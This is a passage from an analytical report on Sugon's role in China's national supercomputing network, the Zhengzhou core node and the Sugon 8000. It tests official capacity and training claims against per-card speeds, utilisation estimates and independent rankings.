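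Sugon operates the network and is its largest known equipment supplier. 人民網 names Sugon as the operator, and He Mujun, who spoke for the platform in November, is president of 曙光智算, a computing-services company that shares Sugon's Chinese brand name. Several people also hold both public and commercial posts. Cao is deputy director of a national research centre for high-performance computing whose director, Li Jun, is Sugon's chairman.

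The platform also resembles the service that Sugon advertised in 2022, which offered a single login to many data centres, with file transfer, AI tools and itemised bills. Experience with that service may help explain why Sugon got the job. Sugon's interests as operator and supplier can conflict, because it should direct users to whichever centre suits them best but gains when centres with its own machines are busy. Published accounts of the network do not cover what Sugon earns from running it or how the platform ranks competing sellers.

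### The Zhengzhou core node

The network's largest site is its core node in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan. It is separate from the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou, whose Songshan supercomputer passed its acceptance review in 2020. Sugon built the core node's clusters under contract. The announcements of the node's opening do not include a price or identify the owner.

Three scaleX clusters, each with about 10,000 cards, began trial operation on 5 February 2026. Cao said that month that the node alone had a fifth to a quarter as much capacity as all of China in 2025. Sugon cites a national count of 962 EFLOPS for June 2025, but the provincial broadcaster's 大象新闻 (Elephant News) reported that the whole of Henan had only 60 EFLOPS in September 2026. Cao must therefore have used a different measure from the national count.

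In April Sugon announced that the node had grown to 60,000 cards. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) described the node as the country's largest facility for AI in science. Sugon's May filing refers to six clusters of 10,000 cards, so the node grew by adding clusters of the same size.

Li Jun and Henan's governor, Wang Kai, formally opened the node on 9 July at a provincial AI conference. The next day, at an industry event, Sugon declared the Sugon 8000 complete, with 100,000 cards, and connected it to the network. 赵广立 reported in *国内首个十万卡AI算力集群“登峰”来了* (2026) that the builders and their partners had tuned more than 300 applications for the node, and that over 70 of them had run at 10,000-card scale. On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, gave a less precise figure of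 "tens of thousands" of Chinese AI chips in operation.

If the count of 100,000 is right, Zhengzhou has about 40% of the network's cards. It also accounts for most of the recent growth, adding 40,000 cards between April and August while the network's total rose from just over 200,000 to about 250,000. The network is therefore less evenly spread across the country than its name suggests, and it depends heavily on one site that Sugon built.

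On 28 November, a state laboratory, Zhejiang University and Sugon connected the node to a superconducting quantum computer. Users can now reach supercomputing, AI and quantum machines through one scheduling system, according to 杨桂芳 of Henan Daily. The developers expect it to help with materials, drugs and weather modelling. They have reported a communication delay of 2.13 microseconds, but no results from such work.

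### Why Zhengzhou, and where next?

Supporters of choosing Zhengzhou point to its central position and its direct connection to China's internet backbone. Zhang Kun of the Henan Academy of Social Sciences told 师喆 and 郭丁然 of Henan Daily, in *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (2026), that the city is at the geographic centre of the eight hubs and within 5 milliseconds of most major cities. Light travels about 1,000 kilometres through fibre in that time, which is enough to reach Beijing and perhaps Shanghai, but not Guangzhou.

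Sun Wei, an engineer at the node, also argued that training needs very short delays. This applies to the links between the cards, which are all inside the site and would be just as short in Inner Mongolia. Zhengzhou's location is more useful for answering requests from users around the country. The site also benefits from being next to a lake, because its cooling system passes heat to the lake water through heat exchangers.

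Henan's own ambition probably mattered too. In 2024 the province set a target of more than 120 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, and it was halfway there two months after the core node opened.

Sugon has announced a second system of 100,000 Chinese-made cards, again for both science and AI. It signed a cooperation agreement with the Beijing science-AI institute (北京科学智能研究院) at the July event, and the partners said they were starting development and construction. They did not announce a location, cost or completion date. Li Bin said that no model can yet use 100,000 cards well. If he is right, the case for a second such machine depends on having enough separate users, or on better software by the time it opens.

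Zhengzhou is outside the eight hubs but belongs to the wider national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网). At the end of 2023, five government departments set out plans for this network to connect general, AI and supercomputing centres across the country, so that users can draw on them together. East Data, West Computing provides many of the sites, and users can find and buy capacity through the National Supercomputing Internet. At its July briefing, the NDRC presented the Zhengzhou node as a major project in the network.

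Other places outside the hubs have also joined the national network. Xiamen's Siming centre, which a district government developed with China Mobile, has become a node, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). Its own and pooled capacity totals more than 2,200 PFLOPS. China Mobile's role also shows that cities have alternatives to Sugon.

Henan has begun to link the two programmes. In June 2026 it opened a provincial platform that sells access to AI models by the token. The platform connects Zhengzhou with computing centres in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei and Qingyang, the Gansu hub's cluster, and with Hami, which is outside the hubs.

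## How much AI training can Sugon's machines do, and who has checked?

Sugon's main speed claim for its AI clusters is "more than 5 EFLOPS" from 10,240 cards, which 李 reported when the company showed the machine in December 2025. This is the peak speed, which the machine would reach only if every arithmetic unit worked at every moment. The December announcement didn't give the numerical precision or the share of the peak that a real training run achieves, and estimating how much training the cluster can do requires both.

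### How fast is one card?

Dividing 5 EFLOPS by 10,240 cards gives 0.49 PFLOPS per card. This is most likely at FP16, because Chinese officials use that precision to count AI capacity. (BF16, another 16-bit format common in training, normally runs at the same speed.) At 0.49 PFLOPS each, the node's 100,000 cards would total 49 EFLOPS, which is consistent with the 60 EFLOPS the provincial broadcaster reported for all of Henan in September 2026. If the Henan total uses FP16 and includes the node, the node's cards can't average more than 0.6 PFLOPS.

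Sugon's figure for the smaller scaleX40 fits less well. Its 28 PFLOPS at FP8 works out at 0.70 PFLOPS per card. Chips usually run about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so each card would reach about 0.35 PFLOPS at FP16, and a cluster of 10,240 would reach 3.6 EFLOPS. If Sugon used an 8-bit format for its December claim, the FP16 speed would be only about 2.5 EFLOPS. The two products may also use different cards.

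Some of Sugon's users have identified the cards they used. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations on CPU/DCU Heterogeneous Clusters* (2026), a paper on plasma simulation, identifies the Sugon 8000's accelerator as the Hygon BW1000, with 64 GB of memory. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image-generating model, lists an older Hygon card, the K100 AI, at 196 TFLOPS (0.196 PFLOPS) at FP16 or BF16. At FP16, Sugon's claim would make the BW1000 about 2.5 times as fast as the K100 AI, which is a large but believable improvement.

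The table compares these figures with Nvidia's and Huawei's. The figures for the two 2025 systems, the GB200 NVL72 and the CloudMatrix 384, come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei's claim for its current Atlas 950 comes from a Jiemian News article, *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026). The figure for a version of Nvidia's recent B300 chip comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

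| System | Chips or cards | Stated speed (PFLOPS) | Precision | PFLOPS per chip or card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon scaleX cluster | 10,240 | over 5,000 | not stated | 0.49 |
| Sugon scaleX40 | 40 | 28 | FP8 | 0.70 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | BF16 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as exhibited | 1,024 | 1,000 | FP8 | 0.98 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | BF16 | 2.50 |
| Nvidia B300 Max-Q | 1 | 2.25 | BF16 | 2.25 |

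If the cluster's speed is given at FP16, a Sugon card is about a fifth as fast as the Nvidia chip in the GB200 and 63% as fast as Huawei's 2025 chip. The Sugon 8000's 100,000 cards would then match the speed of roughly 19,500 of those Nvidia chips, or 271 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The speeds of Sugon's scaleX40 and Huawei's Atlas 950 are both stated at FP8, and at that precision the Sugon card is 71% as fast as Huawei's. Cards that Sugon installed after December 2025 may be faster.

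A 640-card supernode at this rate reaches 0.31 EFLOPS. That is about the same as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and 1.7 times the speed of Nvidia's rack, though Sugon uses nearly nine times as many chips as Nvidia. Sugon's Li Bin said in December that some of the cluster's technology had already surpassed the NVL576, which is on a foreign competitor's roadmap for 2027. Sugon's supernode links more than 576 cards, but its calculating speed doesn't show that it is ahead of Nvidia.

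Memory also limits training. A trillion-parameter model that needs 16 TB during training would fill 250 BW1000 cards, compared with 125 of Huawei's 2025 chips or 84 of Nvidia's. One scaleX640 would hold the model, with about 41 TB of memory if it uses the same card, but engineers would have to split the model into smaller pieces.

Sugon's supernode probably also uses more power for the same work. If a cabinet drew the full 860 kW that its cooling can handle, it would use 2.75 watts per TFLOPS. Tom's Hardware gives whole-system figures of 1.87 for Huawei and 0.81 for Nvidia. Cooling equipment normally has spare capacity, so Sugon's true figure is probably lower than 2.75.

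### From peak speed to a trained model

Model FLOPS utilisation, or MFU, is the share of a cluster's peak speed that does useful work. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processes each second by the number of operations each token needs, then dividing by the peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that each token needs about six operations per parameter, plus a smaller number that grows with the length of the text. Two of the six are a multiplication and an addition to make the model's prediction, and the other four are for working out how to correct each parameter.

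A 5-EFLOPS cluster running at 35% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 useful operations. For comparison, ZOMI, who publishes lectures on AI systems, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.15 × 10^25 operations, on about 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips with a combined peak of 6.28 EFLOPS. OpenAI has not published these figures, so they are outside estimates. The training reportedly took 90 to 100 days, which implies utilisation of 40% to 44%.

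The assumed 35% could easily be too high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%, but explains that large runs fall short because of communication and idle time. When engineers split a model into successive stages, the later stages wait for the earlier ones at the start of each batch. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives figures of 21% for steady running on Nvidia's B300 chips and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

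Results on other Chinese chips vary widely. Zhou and She report that Feixing No. 1, a cluster that the AI company iFlytek launched with Huawei in 2023, at first trained at about 30% of the efficiency of a similar Nvidia cluster. Software improvements raised this to between 84% and 93%. If an Nvidia cluster reached 40% utilisation, a similar Chinese one would reach about 12% before such improvements and up to 37% after them. On that basis, 35% is a fair assumption for a well-tuned Sugon cluster but far too high for a new one.

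The table below estimates how long one 5-EFLOPS cluster would need to train three known models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta used roughly 15 trillion tokens of training data. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

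| Model | Operations (approximate) | Days at 35% utilisation | Days at 18% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 22 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 2.15 × 10^25 | 142 | 277 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 241 | 469 |

One cluster could therefore plausibly train a model like DeepSeek-V3 within a few weeks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology considers an EFLOPS-class cluster of 10,000 cards necessary for pretraining (the long first stage of training) a large general model. Sugon's cluster meets this threshold whichever precision its performance figure refers to. But all three models in the table date from 2023 or 2024, and developers such as xAI now have clusters with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. At 2.5 PFLOPS each, 100,000 chips would reach 250 EFLOPS, about five times the peak of the whole Sugon 8000.

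### Did Zhengzhou have a fifth of China's computing power?

The Zhengzhou node had three clusters of 5 EFLOPS each, or 15 EFLOPS altogether, when Cao Zhennan claimed that it equalled a fifth to a quarter of China's total computing power in 2025.

The National Data Administration's report for 2025 put China's AI capacity at the end of that year at 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, at FP16. The node's share was about 0.9%. To reach a fifth of the total, each of its cards would have needed more than 10 PFLOPS, four times the speed of the Nvidia chip in the GB200. Measuring the node's capacity at 8-bit or even 4-bit precision would not close the gap. The node also falls short of a fifth by number of large clusters. The administration counted 42 with at least 10,000 cards, and the node's three are only 7% of those.

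An older national total does not support the claim either. China's AI capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16 in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua. This implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, almost the same as the 782 EFLOPS that Sugon cites for that month without stating the precision, so the earlier count very probably used FP16 too. Fifteen EFLOPS is 2% of the June 2025 total. Even at its full size of 100,000 cards, the node would have had only about 2% of the June 2026 total.

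Cao may have been comparing the node with scientific supercomputers, which operators rate at FP64. At an assumed 30 TFLOPS per card at FP64, the node would have had 0.9 EFLOPS, and the claim would be true if the national total were 3.7 to 4.6 EFLOPS. That total is believable, since a single Chinese supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, has a peak of 2.7 EFLOPS. Cao may instead have meant the National Supercomputing Internet. The node's 30,000 cards were about 15% of the roughly 200,000 the network had a few months later, and their share of its speed would be higher if they were faster than the older cards. However, Cao's statement in 杨雪's article refers to the country's total, and by the official count it is wrong by a factor of more than 20.

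### What has run on the machines

Li Bin told 杨洁 in July 2026 that the Sugon 8000 had completed full pretraining runs at the 10,000-card scale with leading Chinese model companies. Li listed large language models, semantic models and world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, but did not name the models or the companies. An outsider could easily calculate utilisation from a model's parameter count, the number of training tokens, the number of cards and the running time. Researchers using Huawei's machines have begun to publish such details. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Huawei supernodes, describes its method for counting operations and gives the peak speed used to calculate utilisation, about 353 TFLOPS per chip.

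JuZhou 1.0, a model that generates images on mobile phones, was trained on 224 K100 AI cards in Sugon servers. Those cards have a combined peak of 44 PFLOPS, less than 1% of the speed Sugon claims for its 10,240-card cluster. Adapting the training software took substantial work with Sugon's engineers, according to *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*. The project is good evidence that outside developers can train a generative model on these cards, but it doesn't show how well thousands of newer cards work together on a language model.

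No large model can yet use all 100,000 cards, which Li attributed to unsolved engineering problems. Li told 杨洁 that giving a model that many would hardly improve its performance. Sugon planned to work with model developers on better algorithms.

Scientific programs have gone further. More than 20 had run on the full system by October, according to *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026). The ten projects Sugon presented that month ranged from studying the properties of materials to simulating celestial bodies. 陈 lists earlier simulations of protein folding, of water with trillions of atoms, and of turbulence on a grid of 100 trillion cells.

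These results are compatible with Li's statement about large models. In many simulations, each card handles one region of space and exchanges data mainly with the cards handling neighbouring regions. Scientists can also use extra cards to simulate a larger region. But in training, all the copies of a model must combine their corrections at every step. Adding copies means processing more text per step, and beyond a certain point this barely speeds up learning. A successful simulation on the full system is therefore weak evidence that language-model training could use the full system efficiently.

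Sugon's usage figures are also of little help in judging how much training its machines can do. According to 日照新闻网's *曙光8000上线首周即需求爆满，国产十万卡AI基础设施进入规模应用* (2026), which reads like company publicity, the machine was fully loaded in its first week and processed more than 150,000 jobs a day. Even if all 100,000 cards were busy around the clock, the average job used at most 16 card-hours, whereas a month of pretraining on 10,000 cards takes 7.2 million card-hours. Some jobs may have been large training runs, but nearly all must have been small. The article also states that jobs did not have to queue, which is hard to reconcile with a full machine.

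For inference, Li said that the Sugon 8000 could meet 5% to 10% of China's current token demand if it did nothing else. Based on the official March figure of 140 trillion tokens a day, that is 7 to 14 trillion tokens a day, or about 800 to 1,600 per second for each card. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token would need about a quarter of a card's claimed peak to reach the higher rate. This is possible with an efficient model and many simultaneous users. Larger models and long answers would lower the rate, because cards often wait for data from memory when they generate text one token at a time. Li did not specify a model or give a measured rate, so the claim is best read as a rough estimate of potential.

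### Rankings and outside assessments

No outside source has clearly confirmed even the number of cards. In July the state planning agency spoke only of "tens of thousands" of chips. The Chinese phrase that 赵广立 reported, 数万, normally means a number below 100,000. The agency's spokesperson may have been speaking loosely, or may have counted only the chips then in service, since some of the 40,000 cards added since April may still have been in testing. In October Wang and Ma described the system as "capable of supporting over 100,000" cards, which doesn't show how many Sugon had installed.

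TOP500, the best-known public ranking of supercomputers, does not show how much AI training the Sugon 8000 can do, because the machine is not listed. LineShine leads the November 2026 list, and TOP500 (2026) notes that "no other big system from China was reported". Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* reports that China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States had put Sugon and a Chinese supercomputing centre on its Entity List. The Sugon 8000's absence therefore does not suggest that it performs badly.

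A place on the TOP500 list would confirm that a large machine works, but not that it trains AI well, because the ranking uses a double-precision (FP64) test. LineShine reached 2.20 EFLOPS in that test, 80% of its theoretical peak, according to its TOP500 entry. It came only fourth in a separate test that also uses lower-precision arithmetic.

LineShine's operators have also provided a training result, which Sugon's announcements lack. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*, the machine trained a 6.3-billion-parameter satellite-data compression model at 1.54 EFLOPS at BF16, with a maximum of 2.16 EFLOPS. Each of its processors has a peak of 241 TFLOPS at FP16, according to a report by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra. Tom's Hardware counts 40,960 processors, which would give the machine a peak of 9.9 EFLOPS, so the training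 run achieved about 16% of the peak. A 5-EFLOPS Sugon cluster would need to reach 31% of its peak to match LineShine's training speed.

Sugon's first place in the IO500 is an independent result, but it covers only storage. In *ISC'26 recap* (2026), Lockwood treats it as a sign of China's technical sophistication, noting that Sugon's new all-flash system beat a very large one at Argonne, an American national laboratory. A Sugon press release (2026) identifies the winning product as the ParaStor F9000.

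Industry analysts have judged Sugon mainly by what it has delivered. In *China's AI compute*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, Tao (2026) places Sugon with Huawei and Kunlunxin (a chip company linked to Baidu) among the few vendors that seem to have deployed supernodes commercially at scale. Many competitors are still at the prototype stage or running small trials. The analysis covers announcements at a Shanghai trade conference and includes no performance tests.

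Tao also warns against ranking vendors by card count, because the vendors count different things. Sugon cites 640 cards per rack and a 100,000-card cluster. Huawei cites 64 cards per rack and a system of 1,024, while Alibaba reports more than 560,000 chips delivered to customers. A large number may refer to a working machine, total sales or a design's theoretical maximum size.

Customers also may not need such large systems. Zhou and She found that most supernodes in use in China have fewer than 100 cards. Peng Li, chief technology officer of the chip designer MetaX, told them that 64 cards were enough for many current models and that larger supernodes could add unnecessary cost. MetaX sells a 64-card cabinet, so Peng has a commercial reason to favour that size. He also said that China could broadly build clusters of around 10,000 cards, but that keeping a network stable over long periods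 becomes far harder towards 100,000. This agrees with Li Bin's account of what the Sugon 8000 has and has not yet done in training.
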